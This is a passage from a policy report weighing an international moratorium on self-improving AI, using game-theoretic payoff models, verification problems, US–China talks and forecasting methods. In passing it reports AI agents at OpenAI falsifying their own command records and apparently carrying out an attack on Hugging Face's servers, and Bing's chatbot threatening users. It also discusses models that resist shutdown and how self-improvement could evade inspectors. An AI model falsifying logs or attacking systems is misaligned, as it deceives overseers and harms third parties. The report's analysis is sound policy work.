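Here p is a state's chance of winning, s is the chance that its own system is safe, and r is the chance that its rival's system is safe. The chance of safety is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

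The chance of winning depends on the state's lead, L, and on a measure of uncertainty, σ (sigma):

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L/σ))

A state that races while its rival pauses adds 0.15 to its lead. If the two states are otherwise level and σ is 0.1, the one that races wins 82% of the time.

### From a race to an agreement to stop

The table applies these formulas to two equal states that face the same choices, when the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1. It gives one state's expected payoff in points, where a safe win is worth 100 and a safe loss is worth 0.

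| Cost of losing control | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 50 | 57 | 6 | 28 |
| 400 points | 50 | 20 | −31 | −18 |
| 1,000 points | 50 | −53 | −104 | −108 |

The 57 in the top row, for example, is the expected payoff for a state that races alone and wins 82% of the time. Of its wins, 85% are safe and score 100 points, while the other 15% score −100, so a win averages 70 points. A loss scores 0, so the expected payoff is 82% of 70, or about 57.

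When the penalty for losing control is 100 points, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 57 points rather than 50 if the other pauses, and 28 rather than 6 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 28 each, though each would have got 50 if both had paused. This is the "prisoner's dilemma" that critics of a moratorium usually have in mind.

At 400 points, a state should do whatever it expects its rival to do. If the rival pauses, pausing is better because it yields 50 rather than 20, but if the rival races, racing is still better. An agreement to pause can now last, since neither side gains by breaking it, but a lack of trust could lead to a race that neither wants. At 1,000 points, pausing is better whatever the rival does, though only slightly better if the rival races.

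The rows have the same technology and rivalry and differ only in how bad each government thinks it would be to lose control. A mutual pause becomes possible at 159 points, and at 886 points pausing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does.

At 200 points, each government should pause only if it is at least 79% sure that its rival will too, but at 400 points, 31% is enough.

### When stopping serves a state's own interest

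In general, a state that expects its rival to pause should pause as well if

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1

where q is its chance of losing when both states make the same choice. If it expects its rival to race, it should pause only if

C ≥ (0.85W / 0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × q − 1

For two equal states, the three cases that Roussel and colleagues plot come out as follows:

| | Mutual pause possible from | Pausing always better from |
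|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 159 points | 886 points |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | 76 points | 216 points |
| Smaller prize, little uncertainty (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 81 points | 591 points |

A smaller winner's advantage makes it easier to stop because coming second does less harm. For example, that advantage would shrink if a country that built safe superintelligence shared its medicines and technology. More uncertainty also makes it easier to stop, because cutting corners improves the chance of winning less when luck plays a larger part.

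Roussel and colleagues describe σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but σ doesn't represent that doubt in their equations, because one of the two states always builds superintelligence. The model leaves out that a government might see no point in a moratorium if it doubted that anyone could build superintelligence.

The model also makes assumptions that favor a pause. When both states pause, one of them still wins, and its system is perfectly safe. The model therefore assumes that the time would be well spent, and it leaves out the people who die during the wait.

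The result also depends heavily on the 15% risk from racing. If the risk were only 5% and racing gave the same advantage in speed, a mutual pause would become possible at 677 points instead of 159. The paper shows that selfish governments could agree to stop, but not that today's governments are close to doing so.

### What a lead changes

Suppose the frontrunner has a lead of 0.2, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1. It wins 88% of the time if both states race, and still wins 62% of the time if it pauses alone. It should pause whatever its rival does if the loss from losing control exceeds 135 points. The laggard has more to gain from cutting corners, so it should join the pause only if that loss exceeds 356 points. Between those two figures, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races, a situation Roussel and colleagues call "subversion".

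When the lead exceeds 356 points, both states pause and neither has to trust the other, because the frontrunner would have paused anyway. A large lead makes a pause easier for the leader and harder for the follower. American limits on chip exports to China might have both effects.

The model also gives a rough estimate of the total risk of catastrophe. The risk is 15% if both states race, 12.3% if one of two equal states pauses alone, and 5.7% if a frontrunner with a lead of 0.2 pauses alone.

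These figures assume that every racer is equally careful, but the main worry about a partial pause is that the rival is less careful. Suppose the state considering a pause would run a 15% risk by racing and its rival would run a higher one. If the two are level, a one-sided pause raises total risk once the rival's own risk exceeds 24%. If the pausing state has a lead of 0.2, that threshold rises to 51%. A clear leader can therefore reduce total risk by stopping alone even if its rival is about three times as dangerous, but a country that is barely ahead can do so only if its rival's risk is much closer to its own.

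A government may refuse to pause alone even when doing so would reduce the risk for everyone. In the game between equal states with a penalty of 400 points, stopping alone cuts the chance of catastrophe, but the state that stops ends up with −31 points instead of −18 because it usually loses to its rival. Someone who doesn't mind which country wins should still want that state to stop. Much of the disagreement about one-sided pauses is about how bad it would be to lose to China, which has little to do with how dangerous AI is.

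### More players and different fears

By the same reasoning, with five equal states instead of two, the loss at which a mutual pause becomes possible rises from 159 points to 314. It never exceeds 418 however many states join, so adding states does not by itself make an agreement impossible. But trust becomes harder with more states. If each of the other four independently has a 90% chance of keeping its word, the chance that all four do is only 66%.

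Companies add more players, but a government can bind its own companies by law. Without a law, they face the same dilemma as states. The heads of several rival American laboratories called for slower development in September, but Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* warns that their competing incentives may prevent a slowdown. The model also ends when someone builds superintelligence, though a state that had lost the race might still build its own, less carefully.

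The model's stronger assumption is that both states fear losing control equally. If one government rates the harm from losing control at 100 points and the other at 1,000, the first will race whatever its rival does, and the second will pause even though it knows its rival is racing. The more worried government is at a disadvantage in this game, so it has good reason to share evidence of the danger. A little of this already happens in unofficial talks. At a meeting in Dubai in November 2025, American and Chinese experts worked through specific scenarios to clarify what each side meant by "loss of control", according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025).

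Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' fears are growing. They cite FLI's 2023 letter with over 30,000 signatures, polls in which many Americans called AI a threat to humanity, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed in Britain that November. They also cite President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Most of this evidence is from 2023 and 2024, and little of it concerns the Chinese government. The incidents of 2026 may have worried governments more than anything on their list, but worry among experts and voters does not always change what a government does.

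### What inspectors would have to detect

An agreement also needs some way to check that each side has stopped, though the checks need not be perfect. Even when the penalty for losing control is only 100 points, a state gains just seven points by cheating on a mutual pause undetected. If its rival catches it and both then race on equal terms, it gets 28 points instead of the 50 it would get by keeping to the pause. A 24% chance of getting caught is enough to make cheating worse on average than keeping to the pause, provided that inspectors catch the cheater before it builds a lead.

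Inspectors looking for a large training run would need to know who owns the most advanced chips and whether thousands of them are training a single model. Few factories make the best chips, and a data centre that uses as much electricity as a town is hard to hide. The largest runs therefore seem easier to detect than Brookings suggested in 2023, when it argued that violations would be nearly impossible to detect without a whistleblower because data and computing power have so many legitimate uses. It is harder to tell from outside a data centre whether its chips are training a model or serving customers, and a developer could spread one run over several sites.

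Anthropic itself has called AI training "far easier to conceal than missile silos". In *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*, Jungpil Hahn of the National University of Singapore adds that nuclear inspection took decades to build and still has serious gaps, and that states are now far less willing to accept the burdens of inspecting AI. Hahn concludes that a pause is unlikely.

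RSI inside a company is much harder to detect than a training run. Thousands of agents read papers, write code and run small experiments on the same chips, and often with the same models, that serve paying customers, so electricity use need not change. The result may be a better training method that fits in a few pages of code, which the company can save until the pause ends or use in a run small enough to be legal.

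To detect this, inspectors would need the agents' logs, the company's code and its experiment records, which are among its most valuable secrets. Anthropic withheld much of the key evidence from METR's published assessment, so it would be very unlikely to show more to Chinese officials. Chinese companies would be just as reluctant to open their records to Americans. Even complete logs may mislead inspectors, since agents at OpenAI have falsified their own command records.

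Inspectors might also notice that a company's new model was better than its known methods and chips could explain, but by then the company would already have benefited from cheating. Finding out a few months late might not matter much if progress were slow, but with RSI the delay could give the company a decisive lead.

Rivals could probably verify a limit on large training runs well before they could verify a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI). Such a limit might slow RSI, but AI agents could keep looking for better algorithms.

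### Where the United States and China stand

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI risks, but their public commitments are far from a moratorium. They held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of trade talks in the United States, China's commerce ministry confirmed (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit later that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026).

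Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides planned to warn each other promptly of serious incidents, and that he expected them to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that he has also suggested discussing how to respond to autonomous agents that nobody can control.

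Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before the channel can work, each government must require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. A moratorium would need both steps and inspections.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to Bessent, agreed that people must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the governments left this out of their written statements, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither has explained how it would monitor compliance. China's account of the meeting did promise more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces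 Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear whether the round took place.

Neither Xi nor Trump has suggested that he would stop. Xi told Trump that their countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), but that is compatible with racing to build it. China wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, whereas Trump told the Shenzhen summit that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", though he added that the technology had "some bad elements" and needed watching.

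Competition over chips has meanwhile intensified. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The best chip China can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, but AsiaOne reports that China has ordered few while it tries to develop its own. Bessent thinks those efforts are "probably many years behind".

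Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations event that the United States was ahead in AI but that China was close enough to believe it could catch up. If he is right, the United States has some time to spend on safety, but probably not enough for a pause of several years that China did not join.

The United States could stop large training runs for, say, three months and extend the pause only if China did the same and accepted inspections. If China refused, the United States would lose at most three months of its lead. If China agreed, inspections could start at the two countries' largest data centres, where cheating is easiest to detect. Such an offer would require an American president who wanted a pause, and Trump has shown no sign of wanting one.

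## Does judging a moratorium require more foresight?

Nobody knows whether self-improving AI will speed up or level off, how much warning people would get before it became dangerous, or how much a pause would improve safety. Even so, people may be able to sensibly favour or oppose a moratorium without waiting for technology foresight (organised study of how a technology may develop, done to inform decisions).

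Governments face the same difficulty with AI in general. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts on limited evidence may adopt useless or harmful rules, while one that waits may leave people unprotected. Waiting doesn't guarantee better evidence, because developers keep private much of what they know about their systems.

### What could change the answer

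| Unknown | Favours a moratorium if | Counts against one if |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the feedback loop | Each round of improvement speeds up the next | Progress levels off once AI does the research |
| Warning time | Danger could follow the first clear signs within weeks | Clear signs would come years ahead |
| Speed of safety research | A pause would let it catch up | It would hardly advance, or would keep up without a pause |
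| Leakage | Few developers could carry on elsewhere | Less careful developers would take over |
| Size of the benefits | Existing and specialised AI can provide most of them | Only self-improving AI could provide them soon |

A strong feedback loop is a good reason for everyone to pause together, but a weaker reason for one country to pause alone, because the leading country would lose more of its lead every month.

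Leakage includes secret research as well as work by foreign rivals. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), which considers a moratorium on AI systems that might be conscious, warns that a ban could push research underground, where safety standards would be lower, and could provoke a public backlash that made later regulation harder. Both concerns apply to self-improving AI, although a secret project would struggle to hide the largest data centres.

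Someone can form a view without settling any of these unknowns. An unknown matters to a decision only if resolving it could change the decision.

### What foresight is worth

Suppose a pause causes 1 unit of harm and works perfectly. Going ahead causes 20 units of harm if the feedback loop is dangerous and none if it isn't. If the chance of danger is p, going ahead causes 20p units of harm on average, so pausing is better when p exceeds 5%.

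Now suppose that a perfect forecaster could reveal the truth first. People would pause only if the loop were dangerous, at an average cost of p. The forecast is worth the amount it saves:

value of foresight = (the smaller of 1 and 20p) − p

At 4%, for example, people with no forecast would go ahead, with an average loss of 0.80. The forecast would reduce that to 0.04, so it is worth 0.76.

| Chance of danger | Best choice without a forecast | Value of a perfect forecast | Value of a forecast that is right 80% of the time |
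|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Go ahead | 0.19 | 0 |
| 4% | Go ahead | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 5% | Either | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| 10% | Pause | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| 20% | Pause | 0.80 | 0 |
| 50% | Pause | 0.50 | 0 |

Foresight is most useful when the estimated chance of danger is near the threshold for pausing. An ordinary forecast, right 80% of the time, can't change the decision of someone who starts at 50%. A forecast of danger would confirm the decision to pause, and a forecast of safety would lower the estimate only to 20%, still four times the 5% threshold. Such a forecast can change the decision only if the starting estimate is between about 1.3% and 17%.

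People whose estimates are well outside that range can therefore decide now. Someone at 50% still has a reason to fund research, because perfect foresight would spare them an unnecessary pause half the time. But they have no reason to delay the decision to wait for an ordinary forecast.

For the same reason, better forecasts may not end the public argument. A forecaster who predicts safety would have to be right more than 95% of the time to change the mind of someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 50%. A forecaster who predicts catastrophe would have to be right about 84% of the time to sway someone who puts the risk at 1%.

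The threshold depends on invented figures for losses. If the pause caused a loss of 5 instead of 1, the threshold would be 25%. If the loss stayed at 1 but leakage meant that a pause removed only half the danger, the threshold would be 10%. Someone who feels sure about the danger may still need to know more about how much loss a pause would cause and whether it would work.

### The Collingridge dilemma

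Useful knowledge may also come too late. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time they do know, businesses and customers depend on it, and change is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the car. In 1908 its design was easy to alter, but nobody could foresee how much air pollution it would cause.

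Collingridge thought control was still possible despite this. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* lists his remedies, which include keeping several technical options open and choosing designs that tolerate mistakes. He also preferred many small installations to a few large ones that need costly, specialised infrastructure. The idea is that people who can't predict their mistakes should make them easy to correct. Frontier AI has instead become concentrated in a few companies with enormous data centres.

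*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, argues that the dilemma has proved less disabling than it sounds. Civilian nuclear power, which Collingridge saw as the clearest case of the dilemma, has killed far fewer people than coal. The Chernobyl accident killed about 35 people at the time and may eventually kill about 4,000 through cancer, whereas pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 in 2010 alone. Nuclear engineers built in several layers of protection, and there were relatively few sites to watch. This concentration, which Collingridge disliked, made control easier, and it may do the same for AI.

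According to the article, people have tended to manage risks well when research itself creates them. They have done worse when the danger works in an unfamiliar way or comes from broad, loosely defined capabilities. Self-improving AI fits both descriptions because it happens inside a few laboratories but could cause a kind of harm nobody has dealt with before.

Many of the successes also came after the damage had begun. Governments let people buy millions of dirty cars and cleaned up the exhaust later, which worked because the damage was gradual and mostly reversible. They might not be able to repair the damage after losing control of an AI system.

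### The value of keeping options open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed why irreversible choices deserve extra caution. A government that leaves a valley wild can still build a dam there later, but if it builds the dam, it can't get the valley back. If the government expects to learn more about the valley's worth, leaving it alone has an additional benefit, called option value. This holds even if the government is not averse to risk.

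The earlier example shows how large this benefit can be. Suppose the pause lasts five years and causes a loss of 0.2 a year, the chance of danger is 4%, and nobody can undo a decision to go ahead. If people must choose once and for all, going ahead is better, with an average loss of 0.80 compared with 1 for pausing.

But suppose the first year of a pause would reveal whether the loop was safe. People could then go ahead if it was and finish the pause if it wasn't. The expected loss would be 0.2 plus 4% of 0.8, or about 0.23, which is much less than 0.80. If the year revealed nothing and people then went ahead, they would have lost 0.2 by waiting. The one-year pause is worthwhile if it has at least a 26% chance of settling the question.

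A pause can also close off options. Deaths during it can't be reversed, a country that loses its lead may not regain it, and a temporary ban may become permanent. Option value therefore favours a pause only if going ahead is harder to reverse than waiting and people would learn something in the meantime.

### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, work out how quickly society should adopt a technology that raises economic growth but may turn out to be disastrous. If a disaster strikes, some industries that have adopted the technology can't switch back. In their model, an industry should adopt it once

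extra output now > μ × λ × η × loss if the industry is stuck

Here μ is the chance that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would strike if so, and η is the chance that the industry can't switch back.

Each year without a disaster lowers μ, the probability that the technology is dangerous. In the paper's illustration, μ starts at 20% and λ, the chance of a disaster if the technology is dangerous, is 5% a year. μ then falls to about 13% after ten years without a disaster, 8% after twenty and 3% after forty. Industries should therefore adopt the technology gradually, starting with those where it could do the least damage. If the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, adoption should take about 40 years to reach every industry.

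If the technology raises growth to 3.8%, adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth calls for slower adoption because, in the model, a more powerful technology also does more damage when it goes wrong. A short delay also gives up a smaller share of the total benefit when growth is faster, because more of that benefit lies in the distant future.

Unregulated companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may adopt it first where it could do the most harm to everyone else. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest letting safer industries go ahead while keeping the technology out of the most dangerous ones until a set date. If AI research counts as one of those industries, this is close to a moratorium on self-improving AI, because the laboratories that build AI would have to wait to use it in their research while hospitals and offices could use it now.

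Some of this caution comes from the assumptions in the model. The model's household lives forever, so nobody dies while waiting for a cure. The growth rate also has to stay below the rate at which people discount the future (4% a year in the illustration), which rules out an intelligence explosion.

Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption about learning matters even more. In their model, people learn as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. They defend this by noting that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. But in the model the technology still exists and keeps improving while people wait, so the model supports slow adoption better than a halt to development. If nobody ran self-improving AI for ten years, the lack of a disaster would not be evidence that it was safe.

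Years without an accident can be misleading even when people do use a technology. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that the space shuttle *Challenger* flew successfully nine times before the 1986 disaster, and that this record led engineers to neglect safety warnings.

### Learning by using

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption. In his main model, people discover a harm only by using the technology, and are more likely to notice it if they use it widely, so they learn nothing from a delay.

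The model has two periods. Suppose the technology brings a benefit of 1 in each period but also does damage of 20 if it is harmful, and both periods count equally. The table shows when people should adopt it, depending on the chance that it is harmful. The figures are calculated directly from Gans's payoffs because some formulas in his January 2024 draft contain slips.

| How people discover harm | If they can undo adoption | If they can't |
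|---|---|---|
| They don't | Adopt fully below 5% | Adopt fully below 5% |
| Only through use | Adopt fully below 9.5% | Adopt fully below 2.6%, or partly up to about 6% |
| In a laboratory that always finds it | Adopt fully below 5%, otherwise wait for the result | Adopt fully below 2.6%, otherwise wait for the result |

Suppose that the chance of harm is 8% and that people can undo adoption. Using the technology in the first period loses 0.6 on average, but it shows whether the technology is harmful. In the 92% of cases where it is harmless, people gain another 1 in the second period, so trying it is worth 0.32 on average over both periods. A pause would avoid the early loss, but people would never learn whether the technology was harmless, which it probably was.

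The experiment is less attractive when people can't undo adoption, because any damage continues after they discover it. In that case, they should start on a small scale or not at all.

Gans adds that laboratory tests can miss how people respond to a technology. In schools, for example, AI may make students less motivated by making their work harder to assess, but over time it may also give them personal tuition. He focuses mainly on harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, and sets aside the catastrophic risks people associate with more advanced AI. In later work, he finds that the best policy depends critically on the size of the possible harm relative to the benefit.

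### Which model fits self-improving AI?

People might be unable to undo a loss of control, so the right-hand column of the table applies. It is harder to say how they would discover the danger. A company can't test full RSI in a laboratory before deciding whether to use it, because the laboratory is where it would be used. Smaller tests are possible, but they can be dangerous too, since the Hugging Face attack began as a test.

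Gans is right that some lessons come only from use, and researchers learned one of them from that attack. It seems sensible to allow learning by use where people can undo their mistakes and to forbid it where they can't. Drawing that line requires narrower foresight than predicting where self-improving AI will lead. People would need to know, for example, whether a company could still shut down a model and discard its work after the model had spent three months building its successor. Engineers can rehearse parts of that, although a rehearsal with a cooperative model is weak evidence about one that resists.

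### Uncertainty as a reason to stop

Some supporters of a moratorium think people already know enough to decide. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), argues that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to motivate global enforcement. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) recommends halting first and answering many of the open questions during the halt, when more people would be working on them and governments would be more ready to act. Specialised AI for biology and medicine could continue, and more activities would be permitted as researchers understood AI better.

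This argument still depends on how much harm the pause would do. A 10% chance of catastrophe justifies a pause that removes the danger if the catastrophe is more than ten times as bad as the pause. That is easy to accept for a pause of a year or two, but MIRI's proposed halt could last for decades. At that risk, the break-even formula gives a maximum of about 14 years, counting only people alive today.

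Precaution can also count against a moratorium, because pausing also has dangers. Someone who rejected every policy with a chance of disaster could neither pause nor go ahead. Precaution is more useful when one possible outcome is clearly worse or harder to reverse than the other, such as extinction compared with a few years' delay. It helps much less with a one-sided pause, which could also end in extinction.

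### Trial and error

The science writer Ronald Bailey draws the opposite conclusion from people's ignorance in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* (2023), an article for the libertarian magazine *Reason*. He argues that people are terrible at foresight, especially about disasters. In 1963 the philosopher Bertrand Russell put the odds at three to one against humanity surviving the century. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. In 2002 the geologist Colin Campbell expected oil production to peak around 2022, leading to war and perhaps human extinction.

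FLI's 2023 letter called for developers to build powerful AI only once they were confident that its effects would be positive and its risks manageable. Bailey says this would take nearly perfect foresight. He prefers the usual trial and error, in which developers release weaker systems and learn from them. Parekh argues that benefits are also hard to foresee. In the 1970s, industry leaders could hardly believe that people would want a computer at home, and officials who try to steer AI may likewise block its best uses without knowing it.

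Bailey's examples are a good reason to distrust confident predictions, but they are weaker evidence about extinction, because nobody would be around to list the predictions of extinction that came true. Russell also gave humanity a one-in-four chance of surviving, so its survival doesn't show that he was badly wrong. And if people can't foresee whether going ahead will end in disaster, their ignorance doesn't support the view that it will be fine.

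Trial and error also works only if people can survive and correct their mistakes. Bailey quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wanted to release less powerful versions first so that people would not have to get everything right in one attempt. This is sensible as long as each version is only slightly more capable than the last, but RSI might make the increases larger.

The Hugging Face attack has also weakened two of Bailey's arguments, both of which were reasonable in 2023. He reassured readers that GPT-4 could reason only when someone prompted it, and he quoted the economist Robin Hanson, who asked why anyone should design controls before knowing how future systems would fail.

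### Producing the evidence

Governments could also require developers to produce the missing evidence. Casper and colleagues distinguish "substantive" regulation, which limits what developers may do, from "process" regulation, which governs how they do it. They argue that a lack of evidence can justify postponing substantive limits, but that it is a reason to introduce reporting duties sooner.

They list 15 measures, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, reports on computing power, protection for whistleblowers and prompt reporting of incidents. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them as of February 2025, and the United States had fully adopted one. For self-improving AI, governments would have to add reports on how much of the research was being done by AI.

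Without such duties, the public sees a biased sample of the evidence. Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users in 2023, and the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, because the documents could be used against them in court. Casper and colleagues would require companies to write these documents and let courts compare each company's safety records with those of its competitors.

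Regulators would also have to act on what they learned. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends that regulators, by default, keep updating the rules for technologies about which little is known at first and which carry a small chance of extreme harm. Collingridge wanted something close to this, according to *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025).

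Adaptive regulation may be too slow for RSI. If progress became ten times faster, a regulator that revised its rules once a year would have to account for as much progress in each revision as now happens in ten years. The regulator would probably also need to limit the speed of progress.

A person can reasonably want a moratorium without a forecast, but lawmakers need some foresight to write one. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of Matthijs Maas's book on global AI governance, reports that Maas is sceptical of bans on AI techniques, because many techniques have both good and bad uses or don't correspond to an identifiable harm. Bans have worked better when they draw a clear red line, which requires specifying the harm. Self-improvement is a technique, and the harm people fear from it is loss of control. Lawmakers therefore need at least a rough idea of which kinds of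 self-improvement lead to that harm.

### Who has to prove what?

While the evidence is missing, the decision depends heavily on who has to supply it. FLI's 2023 letter and 2025 statement both put the burden of proof on developers. The letter asked for safety protocols that made AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and the statement would keep the ban on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus on safety.

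Others put the burden of proof on those who want new rules. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand what risk AI adds beyond that of ordinary computer systems. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say that estimates of the risk from human-level AI are not meaningful, because there is no past data to check them against. A group of 17 researchers is more moderate, asking for strong evidence only when a policy is hard to reverse.

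Casper and colleagues are suspicious of such demands. They point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries also called for more evidence to delay regulation, and that five of the 17 researchers had company affiliations that their article did not disclose. These are reasons to check the argument carefully, but they don't refute it. Casper and colleagues also accept that a lack of evidence can count against a strict limit, and a moratorium is one of the strictest limits possible.

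The two-state example shows how to set the standard of proof. If a pause does 1 unit of harm and a dangerous loop does 20, a developer should be able to go ahead once people can be 95% confident that the loop is safe. If the planned pause does 5 units of harm, the required confidence falls to 75%. People who propose a long moratorium should therefore have to show a greater danger than people who propose a short one. Demanding certainty would make sense only if the pause did no harm.

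It also seems fair for developers to produce most of the evidence, whoever wins the argument about a ban. They have the models, records and money, and outsiders can't run the necessary tests without them. Before taking an irreversible step, developers should have to show that it is safe enough, just as a drug company has to test a medicine before selling it.

But drug regulators have trials they trust, while nobody yet has an accepted way to measure the risk of losing control of an AI system. Until someone develops one, a developer can't show 95% confidence in safety, and a critic can't show that the danger is above 5%. A law that put the whole burden of proof on developers would therefore be a moratorium in effect.

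## How well can the course of self-improving AI be foreseen?

Technology foresight methods range from polling experts to building mathematical models. Avin (2024) reviews most of them in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* and concludes that none can reliably predict the future of AI. They can still help someone decide whether to adopt a moratorium, but in different ways.

### Expert panels

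In a Delphi study, which the RAND Corporation pioneered in the 1950s, an organiser sends the same questions to a panel of experts, who answer separately. The answers are anonymous, which makes it easier for panellists to disagree with a famous colleague. The organiser then shows everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons behind them, and the panellists can revise their answers. After two or three rounds, the organiser has a range of estimates and a list of the arguments on each side.

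A Delphi panel could estimate numbers that nobody can look up, such as how far a two-year pause would reduce the risk of catastrophe. But Avin warns that surveys reveal only what people believe, and that all the estimates could be wrong in the same way. Panellists may also move towards the average without learning anything.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit, runs a related project called LEAP. *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year survey of AI experts, the general public and "superforecasters", people who have done unusually well in forecasting contests. FRI repeats some questions to track how opinions change.

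Survey results are easy to misread. FRI revised its first LEAP report after readers found an error in how it had framed a question about other panellists' answers. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment objects that FRI later called superforecasters "bullish" about AI's forecasting ability when the full report was more nuanced. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the matter.

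### Scenarios and role-play

A scenario describes one way the future might go, given assumptions about a few uncertain factors, such as how strong the feedback loop is and whether China joins a pause. A set of scenarios covers each combination of these factors, usually without probabilities. Lawmakers can use scenarios to test a bill. A ban on large training runs might work if progress depends mainly on chips, but fail if AI agents can find much better algorithms in small experiments. Lawmakers who saw both scenarios could add a rule on algorithms without knowing which was more likely.

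The philosopher Philip Brey recommends combining scenarios with advice from users, developers, regulators and ethicists, according to Finland Futures Research Centre's *Futuuri*. Such an assessment can end with advice not to pursue a technology at all. But a vivid scenario may seem more likely than it is, even though each added detail makes it less likely to come true exactly as written.

In a role-play exercise, people act as officials, company executives and foreign rivals while an organiser tells them what has gone wrong, which shows where their plans fail. In April and June 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology ran two exercises about an urgent loss of control at a frontier laboratory. The institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do.

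The events of the following summer fit that finding. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its servers, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report.

Avin considers realistic role-play underused, and his review led to a game called *Intelligence Rising*. Before passing a moratorium, a government could use role-play to rehearse how inspectors would notice a breach and who would have the authority to act on it. The exercise would not show how likely a breach was, and its value would depend on what the participants know.

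### Extrapolating trends

A forecaster can also measure past progress and assume it will continue. The best-known measure of AI agents is METR's "time horizon". METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and finds the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. In METR's figures from January 2026, the time horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. It reached about 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

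METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024, compared with about seven months from 2019 to 2025. In July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up, cited a range of four to seven months. A horizon of one working month, or about 167 hours, is 3.8 doublings beyond 12 hours, so the choice of doubling time makes a large difference:

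| Assumed doubling time | When the horizon would reach a working month |
|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 |
| 4 months | May 2027 |
| 7 months | April 2028 |

METR may be unable to tell which date is right. In May 2026, it estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and said that its current tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. It could add longer tasks, but people would have to do them first. If ten people each attempted 20 tasks that take a month, the work would require almost 17 years of paid time in total.

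Lawmakers can use the trend to estimate roughly how soon agents may be able to work alone for weeks, but not whether those agents could do research with no clear test of success. A 50% success rate is also far too low for much unsupervised work.

### Growth models

Forecasters also use more detailed versions of the growth equation from the start of the report. They enter estimates of inputs such as computing power, the speed at which algorithms improve and how much AI helps researchers, and the model produces a range of dates, each with a probability. They can also change one input, for example by holding training compute constant for two years, and see how far the dates move. Trend extrapolation can't do this, so growth models are the most direct way to estimate how much delay a moratorium would cause.

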